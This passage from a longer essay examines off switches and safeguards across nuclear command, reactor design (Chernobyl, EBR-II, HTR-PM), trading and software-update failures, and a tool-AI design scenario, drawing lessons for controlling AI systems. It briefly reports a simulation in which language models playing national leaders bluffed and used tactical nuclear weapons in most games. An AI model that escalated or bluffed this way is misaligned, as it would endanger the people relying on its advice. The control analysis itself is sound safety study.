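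Submarines do what McNamara wanted his 10,000 missiles to do. Chambers and colleagues write that no enemy currently has a credible way to find them on patrol, so the United States could retaliate even if it lost every silo. They still recommend keeping the option of a quick launch, arguing that it helps deter an attack because an enemy cannot be sure the missiles will still be in their silos when it strikes.

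Submarines that would survive an attack weaken the argument for quick launch, because they already make attacking extremely dangerous. Quick launch adds some uncertainty for the attacker, but it also creates a small risk that a false alarm starts a nuclear war. Nobody has measured either effect. For anyone who gives more weight to the false alarm, ending the reliance on quick launch would reduce the overall risk even if the sensors did not improve.

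The United States also requires evidence from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight on clouds might fool a satellite, but it will not produce a radar echo. The requirement is less effective against someone trying to deceive both. Chambers and colleagues warn that a third party might hack the warning system and insert false data. They add that new missiles that manoeuvre at high speed may leave less time between detection and impact. Faults can also occur in sending launch orders. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

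The Soviet system Perimeter, developed in the 1980s, reduced the human role. It was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. According to the National Security Archive, it operated under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos.

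The Archive calls the system semi-automatic, unlike the "doomsday machine" of popular descriptions, which fires entirely by itself. It also says only Russian records could clarify how the system evolved. Perimeter might have relieved some pressure on Soviet leaders, since they would not have had to launch on warning to be sure of retaliation. But the officers in the bunker would have had to decide without anybody to consult, relying on a machine's assessment of the conditions.

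### Human control and artificial intelligence

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, a US defence law made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

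None of these statements specifies how much time or independent evidence the person in control must have. A president given three minutes to approve an AI system's assessment would satisfy their wording. The APLN's *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026), an appeal from several policy networks, addresses the practical problem more directly. It calls on every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards against false warnings and mistaken use, perhaps through an internal review, which would need no treaty or verification.

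AI could also influence the decision by advising the people who make it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models bluffed and tried to predict each other's moves, and in about 95% of the games at least one of them used tactical nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever chose to give in.

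Twenty-one games are a small sample, and the results may depend heavily on how Payne wrote the scenarios and the list of possible moves. Newer models have also appeared since. The models played leaders with their own aims, so we can learn little from the games about a system that only classifies sensor data. A closer test of Petrov's problem would be to give a model conflicting sensor readings and a deadline, and count how often it recognises the false alarm.

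## Reactors that shut down without being told to

A reactor can run out of control in seconds, while a president has minutes to judge a missile warning. Shah gave the nuclear power plant as an example of a powerful system that people can turn off. Two events in April 1986 show how much the effectiveness of an off switch depends on the machine. On 3 April, engineers in Idaho turned off the coolant pumps of a reactor running at full power, and the reactor shut itself down without damage. On 26 April, an operator at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button, and the reactor exploded seconds later.

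### How heat changes a chain reaction

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases heat and two or three neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Power stays steady if, on average, exactly one neutron from each split causes another. Reactivity measures how far a reactor is from this balance. When it is positive, each generation of splits is larger than the last, and when it is negative, each is smaller. Operators adjust reactivity with control rods, which absorb neutrons.

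If each generation of neutrons took a thousandth of a second and was 1% larger than the one before, a reactor's power would grow about 21,000-fold in a second (1.01^1,000). People can control reactors only because some of the neutrons, less than 1%, appear after a delay of seconds, and a reactor in normal operation needs these neutrons to keep going. Physicists call the delayed share *β*, and if reactivity rises above it, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons.

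Heat also changes reactivity, and the reactor's design determines whether it rises or falls. Water slows neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium, but it also absorbs some of them. In most power reactors the slowing matters more, so the reaction weakens when the water boils. At Chernobyl, graphite slowed the neutrons and the water mainly absorbed them. Boiling therefore strengthened the reaction, which produced more heat and more steam. Engineers call steam bubbles "voids", so Chernobyl had a positive "void coefficient".

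Heating the fuel slows the reaction through a separate effect. Most of the uranium in the fuel is uranium-238, which captures neutrons of certain energies, usually without splitting. As the fuel heats up, the uranium-238 nuclei vibrate faster and capture neutrons over a wider range of energies, so fewer remain to continue the reaction. This "Doppler feedback" begins almost as soon as the fuel gets hotter.

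The "power coefficient" combines all these effects. If it is negative, an accidental rise in power reduces reactivity until the rise stops, but if it is positive, the rise increases reactivity, which raises power further.

### The shutdown button at Chernobyl

Chernobyl's reactor corrected small errors in normal operation. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the UN's nuclear agency, explains how it lost that property. With fresh fuel, losing all the cooling water would have reduced reactivity by about 2*β*. Once the plant had settled into routine refuelling, the same loss would have added 4*β* to 5*β*. The design documents gave a negative void coefficient for both conditions. The designers had allowed operators to remove fixed neutron absorbers from the core as the original fuel burned up. Removing them raised the coefficient and made it very sensitive to the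 number of control rods still inserted.

On the night of the accident, the operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly keep the coolant pumps running. The reactor was at low power, and the water entering it was close to boiling. The operators had also withdrawn so many control rods that fewer than the required equivalent of 15 remained. In this state the power coefficient was positive. As the turbine slowed, four of the eight pumps slowed too, and more of the water turned to steam.

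The control rods were also flawed. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing section, which kept water out of the channel when the rod was up. When the rod was fully withdrawn, this graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started to descend, the graphite pushed that water out of the lower core before any absorber arrived, so the shutdown command increased reactivity there for the first few seconds. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in because they had to push through water in narrow channels.

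According to a timeline from Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the button at 01:23:40, and alarms for a rapid rise in power came on three seconds later. The operating log for 01:24 records that there were severe shocks and that the rods had stopped before reaching the bottom.

Experts disagree about whether the slowing pumps or the button started the runaway. The IAEA thinks the button may well have been decisive, but questions whether this matters, because a pump failure or a broken fuel channel could have set off almost the same accident. The enclosure around the core could withstand the rupture of about two fuel channels. If more broke at once, the pressure would lift the 2,000-tonne cover and tear the remaining channels apart, so the structure itself made a common-cause failure possible.

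Engineers at another Soviet-built plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, had discovered the effect of the graphite in 1983. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised to change the rods, but never changed them. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise, though they arose at Chernobyl in almost every detail. These conditions were also hard for the operators to notice. The computer that calculated how much control-rod capacity remained in the core was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. The operators thought the minimum of 15 rods was meant to help them spread power evenly, and didn't know that it also kept the void coefficient down.

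Soviet officials told the IAEA in 1986 that the operators had broken a series of rules. The 1992 report withdrew part of this account because some of those rules, such as a ban on long operation at low power, had not existed.

This is a serious problem for the undo-button argument, because the button made things worse when the operators needed it. Shah's distinction between optimisers and other systems would not have helped, since the reactor was not searching for a way to defeat its off switch. An off switch that works on ordinary days may still fail in an emergency. But the failure at Chernobyl was predictable, because someone had measured the effect three years earlier. Longer absorbers or a ban on fully withdrawing the rods could have reduced the danger.

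### The tests in Idaho

EBR-II was a small experimental reactor that produced 62.5 megawatts (MW) of heat. It used metal fuel and sat in a large pool of liquid sodium, which carried the heat away. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory tested it in two ways on 3 April 1986 (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987, *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*).

In the first test, the engineers turned off the coolant pumps while the reactor was at full power. They had bypassed the circuits that normally shut it down when flow is lost. The pumps took about 95 seconds to stop. The sodium in the core heated up and the core's materials expanded, so more neutrons escaped and the reaction died away. Temperatures peaked after about 90 seconds and then fell. Allowing for uncertainty, the engineers had predicted that the metal cladding of the hottest fuel could reach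 802 °C. Temperatures measured near the top of the core agreed well with their predictions, and nothing was damaged.

The usual limit for foreseeable faults was 715 °C, so the engineers had to show beforehand that the fuel could survive a short time above it. They heated samples in a furnace and ran one fuel assembly in the reactor at high temperature until it leaked. They could also lower the peak temperature by making the pumps slow down more gradually. They predicted a peak of 672 °C if the pumps took 300 seconds to stop, and 604 °C if they took 600 seconds. A heavier spinning pump slows more gradually, which gives the core more time to expand before it loses its cooling.

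In the second test, the engineers stopped the sodium loop that carried heat from the pool to the power station's steam equipment. This time they left the normal shutdown circuits on, but temperatures never rose far enough to trigger them. The sodium entering the core became hotter, the structures there expanded, and power fell to almost nothing. Going from full power to zero adds about 0.30*β* of reactivity, which the warming at the core's inlet has to cancel. Each degree Fahrenheit of warming there removes about 0.004*β*, so the required rise is about 75 °F (42 °C).

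The 0.30*β* appears because Doppler feedback weakens the reaction as fuel heats up and strengthens it as fuel cools, so it resists a shutdown as well as a runaway. Metal fuel conducts heat well and runs only slightly hotter than its coolant, which keeps this resistance small. The more common oxide fuel runs much hotter inside, so Planchon and colleagues expected a reactor that used it to respond much less favourably to the same two failures.

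The engineers had other safeguards besides the reactor's physical feedback. They kept a special circuit ready to shut the reactor down if it became too hot, and they would have needed it if both pumps had stopped abruptly in one of the high-power tests. They also disconnected the motors that moved the control rods, because a rod withdrawn by mistake could have overpowered the feedback.

The programme is a good example of Shah's proposal to give a system more freedom as it earns trust. The engineers ran 19 loss-of-flow tests, beginning at about 17% of full power, and compared each result with a prediction before moving on. This worked because the same equations applied at 17% and at 100%, and because the engineers could check their predictions with thermometers.

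### Pebbles and graphite blocks

China's HTR-PM, at Shidao Bay in Shandong province, is a commercial plant with two helium-cooled reactors. Each reactor contains a heap of graphite balls the size of billiard balls, and each ball holds about 12,000 uranium fuel particles with heat-resistant coatings. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report that operators tested each reactor once, in August and September 2023, while it was producing 200 MW of heat. The operators switched off power to the cooling equipment and let heat escape through the reactor's walls. Duckett reports in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* that engineers monitored temperatures for 50 hours. Temperatures rose to around 900 °C, far below the 1,620 °C that the fuel particles can withstand, then fell and levelled off.

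The tests showed that the heat remaining after a shutdown can escape without pumps, but not that the reactors can stop the chain reaction unaided. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an analysis by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS, points out that the loss of power triggered an automatic shutdown, which inserted the control rods.

*Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR* (Nagasumi, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 test of Japan's HTTR, a 30 MW research reactor with fuel in graphite blocks. Operators stopped the flow of helium coolant at full power and held the control rods still. Power fell below 1% of full power in about 13 minutes. About 14 hours later the chain reaction started again, because the core had cooled and some of the xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, had decayed. Power rose briefly to 2.5% and settled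 at about 1.2%. JAEA's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) adds that the fuel stayed below its design limit of 1,600 °C throughout.

The reactor's power had therefore fallen to a very low level, but it had not fully shut down. Operators inserted the rods after 16.5 hours to end the test. Water-cooled panels around the vessel ran throughout.

In earlier HTTR tests of the opposite error, operators pulled the central pair of control rods out by 20 to 40 millimetres at 80% power. Power jumped, and feedback then stabilised it without intervention, but at a higher level than before.

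### Active, passive and inherent safety

Engineers distinguish three kinds of protection. Active safety needs something to detect a problem and act on it, such as a sensor that starts an emergency pump. Passive safety works without a command or outside power, as when heat escapes through a vessel's walls. Inherent safety removes the hazard. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz made this idea famous in the 1970s with the maxim "what you don't have, can't leak". For example, a factory that makes a poisonous chemical only as it uses it has much less to release than one that stores tonnes of it in tanks with alarms and sprinklers.

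No working reactor is inherently safe by Kletz's standard, because it always contains radioactive material. GRS cites IAEA advice from the early 1990s against calling a whole reactor inherently safe, and prefers to say that the HTR-PM has inherently safe characteristics. This is the better description, because the design rules out a meltdown from lost cooling but not other accidents.

Stopping the chain reaction is not enough, mainly because of decay heat. The fragments of split nuclei keep releasing heat, at roughly 6% of full power immediately after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami then disabled the power supplies for their cooling systems, and decay heat melted three reactor cores.

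The HTR-PM avoids this by producing little heat in a large space. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* gives its power density as 3.2 MW per cubic metre, about one thirtieth of that in an ordinary pressurised water reactor. The core's size also matters, because doubling its height and width at the same power density would give it eight times as much heat but only four times the surface to lose it through. *Testing the feasibility of multi-module HTR NPP* (Dong, 2025) explains that designers therefore usually keep each reactor to about 200 MW of heat and build several for a large plant.

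This safety makes electricity from the HTR-PM about 20% more expensive than electricity from a pressurised water plant, though the reactor's developers hope mass production will close the gap. Wentworth predicted that competitors would reject safeguards with such drawbacks, and pressurised water reactors are still by far the most common kind.

Temperature feedback also does little about some other hazards. Air or water that leaks into a hot graphite core can corrode it, and water also raises reactivity. Steam in the HTR-PM's generator is at a higher pressure than the helium, so a leak would flow towards the reactor. The designers placed the generator lower than the core and made it possible to isolate. Moisture can also disable active safeguards. At the American Fort St Vrain plant in 1984, six of 37 pairs of control rods failed to insert after water got into the helium.

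### What an AI system would need instead

In a reactor with negative feedback, the heat that makes it dangerous also weakens the reaction, so the correction begins whether or not anybody recognises the danger. AI systems have no such connection between danger and correction. A program uses no more electricity to write a harmful instruction than a harmless one. Engineers could add a detector that switches the program off when it is about to do harm, but that is active safety, and it brings back the translation problem.

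One kind of runaway resembles a chain reaction. Suppose an AI system divides its work into tasks, and each task creates 1.1 new ones on average. After 50 rounds it would have about 117 times as many tasks as at the start. Nothing slows this growth if the system automatically rents more computers as the queue gets longer. But if every task has to share the same few computers, the rate of work cannot rise above what those machines can do, even if nobody understands what has gone wrong.

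Limits on what a system holds and can reach also work for software as they do for reactors. The HTR-PM is safe from meltdown because its core never produces more decay heat than its walls can lose at a tolerable temperature. A purchasing program with £1,000 in its account and no right to borrow cannot spend more than £1,000, however badly it misreads an order. An AI system with no connection to a missile's controls cannot launch the missile directly.

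But these limits apply to money, work and access, and harm may not be proportional to any of them. Reactor engineers can calculate the highest temperature the fuel will reach and compare it with the temperature at which its coatings fail, but no equation gives the most harm a page of advice can do once somebody acts on it. AI developers also lack equations like those that let EBR-II's engineers predict the results of a full-power test from tests at lower power.

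Software limits are also easier to remove than physical ones. Chernobyl's operators could bypass some safety circuits by connecting a wire between two terminals, and in some circumstances the procedures allowed it. A company can raise an AI system's budget or give it a new permission just as quickly. But no one could raise the power density of the HTR-PM's core thirtyfold without building a different reactor.

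## Trading and update software that fails in minutes

A software limit can't stop a program it isn't connected to. The American trading firm Knight Capital had set a $2 million limit on one of its accounts, but nobody had linked the limit to the system that sent out the firm's orders. As a result, a faulty program ran far past the limit on the morning of 1 August 2012.

Trading programs and software updates have no goals and follow their rules exactly, but they can do a lot of damage before anyone understands what is happening. The losses have mostly been money and working time, so people have been able to study the failures afterwards.

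### Knight Capital's eighth server

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, traces the failure to an old program called Power Peg. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Power Peg, one way of doing this, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg could not detect that a customer's order was complete and stop trading.

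In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but the technician who installed the new code missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the scheme began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders to the exchanges. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute of the failure.

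Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell what was causing this. Their monitoring screen lagged behind the trades and did not show the limits. In one attempt to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still had Power Peg, so they began to fail in the same way as the eighth. This made the problem worse, as the shutdown button did at Chernobyl, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a new fault.

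Knight had also missed a warning. From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

An automatic limit would have stopped the router much faster than the staff did. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, and at that rate a working $2 million limit would have taken effect within the first second. Such a low limit might have blocked legitimate business, because the account also held positions from other sources. But even a $200 million limit would have taken effect in about 80 seconds.

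Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send out wrong orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

### Citigroup's 58 million units

On 2 May 2022, software at Citigroup in London carried out a trader's mistaken entry. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The entry screen accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

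This is a small example of the translation problem, and the screen made the mistake hard to see. The trader checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. That morning the field had no price data, so the program used a default price of −1. Multiplying that by 58 million units gave −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields showed the true total, but the trader did not look at them.

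A window then appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the optional ones with a single click. One warning was about the size of the whole basket, but without market data it showed only that the system could not find the total. The missing data had therefore disabled two checks at once, a common-cause failure. A last window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

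The total had fallen from $444 billion because the trader could not override the "hard" limits, which blocked any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. But the basket contained 349 stocks, so the $2 billion limit alone would have let through nearly $700 billion if every order had been just below it. London had no hard limit on the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that a similar limit in London would have stopped the entire basket.

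The execution system rejected another $7 billion of orders and suspended $163 billion more once trading had begun, leaving about $25 billion that it could still sell. Because it was spreading the sales over the day, it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes after trading began. Traders spread out sales to get a better price, but here it also gave the trader time to notice a strange position on another screen, which is the benefit Shah expected from slow operation.

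Citigroup still lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The team that normally watched for such errors was on leave. The colleagues covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders, and telephoned other desks to find out why the market was falling. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's other main financial regulator, fined the bank a further £33.9 million, and pointed out in its *Final Notice* (2024) that it had repeatedly criticised the bank's trading controls since 2018.

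### Limits, kill switches, price bands and halts

Firms and exchanges can stop a bad order at several points. A pre-trade limit rejects an order inside the firm if it is too large or would raise the firm's total exposure too far. A kill switch disconnects a program, or a whole firm, from the market. An exchange's price band blocks any trade too far from recent prices. A trading halt suspends trading in one stock, or the whole market, for a set time.

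None of these safeguards depends on a trader's intent. If a $100 share has a price band of 5% on each side, the exchange will refuse any sale at $94.

Each of these safeguards leaves gaps. A price band does not stop a firm from mistakenly buying a billion dollars of shares at ordinary prices. When one stock is halted, a faulty program can still trade the others. A kill switch that depends on a person's decision may be used too late. At Knight's average rate of loss, a five-minute delay would have cost about $50 million. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the router, and its staff had no instructions on when to disconnect it.

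### Five seconds in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices were already down by more than 4%. In what became known as the "flash crash", they then fell by another 5% to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as fast, according to a report by the SEC and the futures regulator.

A fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. According to the report quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how little time it took.

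A rule like this works if high volume means there are plenty of buyers. But that afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. If 1,000 contracts change hands ten times, the volume is 10,000, and the program sells 900 contracts instead of 90, although no new buyer has arrived. The feedback was positive, as it was at Chernobyl, because selling raised the volume, which led the program to sell more.

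At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange CME stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not execute any (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The safeguard is designed to interrupt a chain of "stop-loss" orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next order.

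The E-mini's price then steadied and began to rise. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51. The market therefore recovered without anyone finding or fixing this source of the trouble. CME Group (2010) credits the five-second pause, which was too short for an investigation but long for a trading program, with giving buyers a chance to come forward.

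The exchange has an interest in saying so, but a staff presentation from the SEC (2010) also dates the rebound to the pause. Still, one event cannot show whether prices would have recovered without the pause. The recovery was also incomplete. The futures industry association FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. The pause also did not prevent a second crisis in individual stocks, some of which traded for as little as a penny.

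The existing market-wide halt did not trigger because it required a 10% fall and the market fell slightly less than that. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the SEC approved new five-minute trading halts in June for any single stock whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. Price bands replaced these halts from 2013, and regulators lowered the first market-wide threshold to 7%.

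FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. A pause is most useful when buyers are ready and the price is wrong. If investors have learned that a large bank is about to fail, they will still want to sell when trading resumes.

### Whether a halt attracts the fall it is meant to stop

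Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins. Economists call this the "magnet effect", because the price seems to be drawn towards the threshold for a halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) analyses it using a mathematical model of investors with different beliefs about the market. In the model, a halt lowers share prices, makes them more volatile and raises the chance that the market will reach the threshold.

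China's experience in January 2016 fits this prediction. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the rule's first day. On 7 January it closed within half an hour of opening, including the 15-minute pause, and the authorities suspended the rule the next day. The thresholds were so close that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do so immediately.

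Some evidence from American markets favours halts. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell far enough to trigger a 15-minute halt on four days, but never reached the next threshold, at 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, though its members were judging their own arrangements. The evidence is too mixed to say that halts generally speed up selling, but the Chinese case suggests that a badly placed threshold can.

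People and programs that anticipate a safeguard may change their behaviour, even if nobody is trying to defeat it, whereas fitting a fuse does not make the current rise. Pre-trade limits largely avoid this problem because each applies to one firm's orders, so other traders have no reason to rush to trade before it takes effect.

### An update that reached 8.5 million computers

Knight's error came from a single server at first, but an error in an update can reach every computer that installs it. The security company CrowdStrike makes a program that watches for attacks from inside the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends the program small files that describe new kinds of attack.

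CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused a worldwide failure. The definition for this type of file listed 21 items, but the program supplied only 20. In every test, the 21st item was set to a "wildcard", which accepts anything, so the program never had to read the missing item. The first few files that CrowdStrike sent to customers also used a wildcard there, and they worked normally. On 19 July 2024 it sent a file that did require the 21st item. The program tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's separate tool for checking files missed the problem because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 items.

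Because none of the earlier tests and releases had used the 21st entry, their success said nothing about whether it would work.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the file had affected 8.5 million computers. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines.

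Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that already had it. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) acknowledged that some kept crashing before they could download the correct version. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that someone had to repair each computer by hand, unless the organisation could automate the work. About 99% of the usual number of CrowdStrike's Windows programs were online again by 29 July, ten days after the failure.

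CrowdStrike had an undo button in Shah's sense and used it fairly quickly. But the reversal could only reach a damaged computer through that computer's own internet connection, which the error had made unusable.

### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. Its engineers could still reach their servers, but they took hours to find out what to undo. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's own account, traces the failure to a change in database permissions that caused duplicate entries in a file used to recognise automated visitors. The file normally had about 60 entries, and the program that read it had a fixed limit of 200. When the duplicates took the file over that limit, the program failed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

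Cloudflare produced a new version of this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network to respond quickly to new kinds of automated traffic. At first some versions were good and others bad, depending on which part of the database had produced them, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers suspected an attack. The trouble began at about 11:20 UTC. The engineers eventually replaced the file with an older version, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

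On 5 December a kill switch caused a second, shorter outage. While responding to a security flaw in other companies' software, Cloudflare's engineers used the switch to turn off a rule that was part of an internal testing tool. They had never used it on that type of rule, and doing so exposed an old bug that made servers return errors. The instruction reached every server within seconds, through a system Cloudflare was already reviewing because of the November failure. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

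### Releasing a change in stages

Software companies can limit such failures by sending a change to a few machines first. If those machines work normally for a time, the company sends the change to a larger group, and so on. Engineers call the first machines "canaries", after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas.

If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped before the file reached the other 8.4 million. If each repair took a technician 15 minutes, the work would have taken about 21,000 hours instead of more than two million. The crashes would have revealed the fault without anyone having to predict it.

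Common faults that appear quickly are the easiest to catch this way. A fault that crashed only one computer in a million would probably get past 85,000 canary machines. This would hardly matter for an ordinary crash, because a full release would crash only eight or nine machines. But if one failure could kill a great many people, Wentworth's objection about the long tail would apply in full. A fault that appears only after a month will also get through if each stage lasts a day.

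Each stage of a rollout must also put the change into use. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but the orders that depended on it did not arrive until 1 August, so the first real trial of the code involved all eight servers at once.

Delaying updates is also risky, because CrowdStrike's files describe new attacks and a computer that waits a day for one lacks that protection for a day. This is a milder form of the "always/never" conflict in nuclear weapons. CrowdStrike had resolved it differently for different kinds of update. It released new versions of its program in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it sent the small files to everyone at once because they were supposed to be quick and were not, strictly speaking, code.

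### What people knew before the loss

Wentworth's test for safeguards of this kind was whether people know in advance what could go wrong or, failing that, whether they survive the first failure. Applied to these cases, it gives the following picture:

| Failure | Safeguards beforehand | Changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Five-second futures pause; market-wide halt at 10% | Halts for single stocks, then price bands; lower market-wide threshold |
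| Knight, 2012 | Legal duty to control orders; an account limit with no automatic effect | Independent review of its limits and software releases, required by the SEC |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Limits on each stock; basket limit in New York only | Basket limit in London; lower limit on each stock |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | File checker; staged release of program code | Check on the length of the list; staged release of files |
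| Cloudflare, 2025 | Staged release of program code | Commitment to stage configuration changes too |

In most of these cases, the company already used the missing safeguard elsewhere. Citigroup had it on another desk, and CrowdStrike and Cloudflare used it for another kind of update. Their engineers did not foresee the particular fault, but they had long known that a typing error can create an enormous order and that an update can crash a computer. Wentworth worried about dangers that nobody can foresee, whereas these companies knew of the general danger and still left part of their systems unprotected until they suffered losses.

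After a loss, the remedy could be very quick. Citigroup added the basket limit in London 11 days after the error, but nine years after it was introduced in New York. Adding a safeguard only after a loss is tolerable when the loss is $48 million, but not when the failure could destroy a city.

Even a rule may not be enough to get such limits in place before a loss. Knight was already legally required to control its orders, and its compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself failed. Ten years later Citigroup was testing its trading systems one at a time, and the Prudential Regulation Authority criticised it for not testing how an order moved through all of them. Either firm could have deliberately entered an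 absurd order in a simulated market to see how far it would get.

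## An AI design tool whose answer is dangerous

Nobody can withdraw a design once enough people have copied it, whereas Citigroup's trader could cancel a mistaken order and Cloudflare could replace a bad file with an older one. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), Wentworth argues that a tool AI that produces only text and designs can be dangerous even though people decide what to build.

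### The generator in the garage

In the scenario, someone asks a future language model to design a fusion generator that is cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The user builds it, finds that it works and puts the plans online, and soon much of the world has cheap, clean power. But the design is also easy to turn into a bomb. The user would have learned this by asking the model, but never thought to ask. Sooner or later other people notice, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

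The tool makes no mistake in this story. It answers the question correctly and leaves every action to people.

Wentworth first concludes that limiting an AI to reversible actions is not a workable safeguard, because sharing information is irreversible and an AI that shares no information is useless. This is a good objection to relying on an undo button, but it leaves some room for Shah's other safeguard, slow operation. The irreversible step is publishing the plans, not receiving them. If the user had waited a year and shown the plans to a few weapons experts before publishing, one of them might have noticed the danger.

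Wentworth's second conclusion is that users cannot be responsible for safety, because they don't know which questions to ask. The operator of a table saw can see what the blade might do. AI would be most valuable on problems too complicated for people to understand, where the dangers are also hardest to see. Some table saws now stop when the blade touches skin, which protects even a careless operator. Wentworth argues that AI needs a similar safeguard, supplied either by its designers or by the system itself. The more complicated the problems an AI can solve, the more it needs its own model of what people want.

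As an easier remedy, the tool's developer could add a standard question to every request, such as "Could someone turn this into a weapon?" That question would have been enough here. But standard questions cover only the kinds of harm that somebody has thought of, and a broader one, such as "What could go wrong if a million people had this?", brings back the translation problem.

### Risk per use and risk per design

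In the comments, Wentworth told a story about an aircraft whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and next to each other. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear by accident. The engineers fixed this by putting a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. Telling pilots to be more careful would have left some chance of a mistake at every landing.

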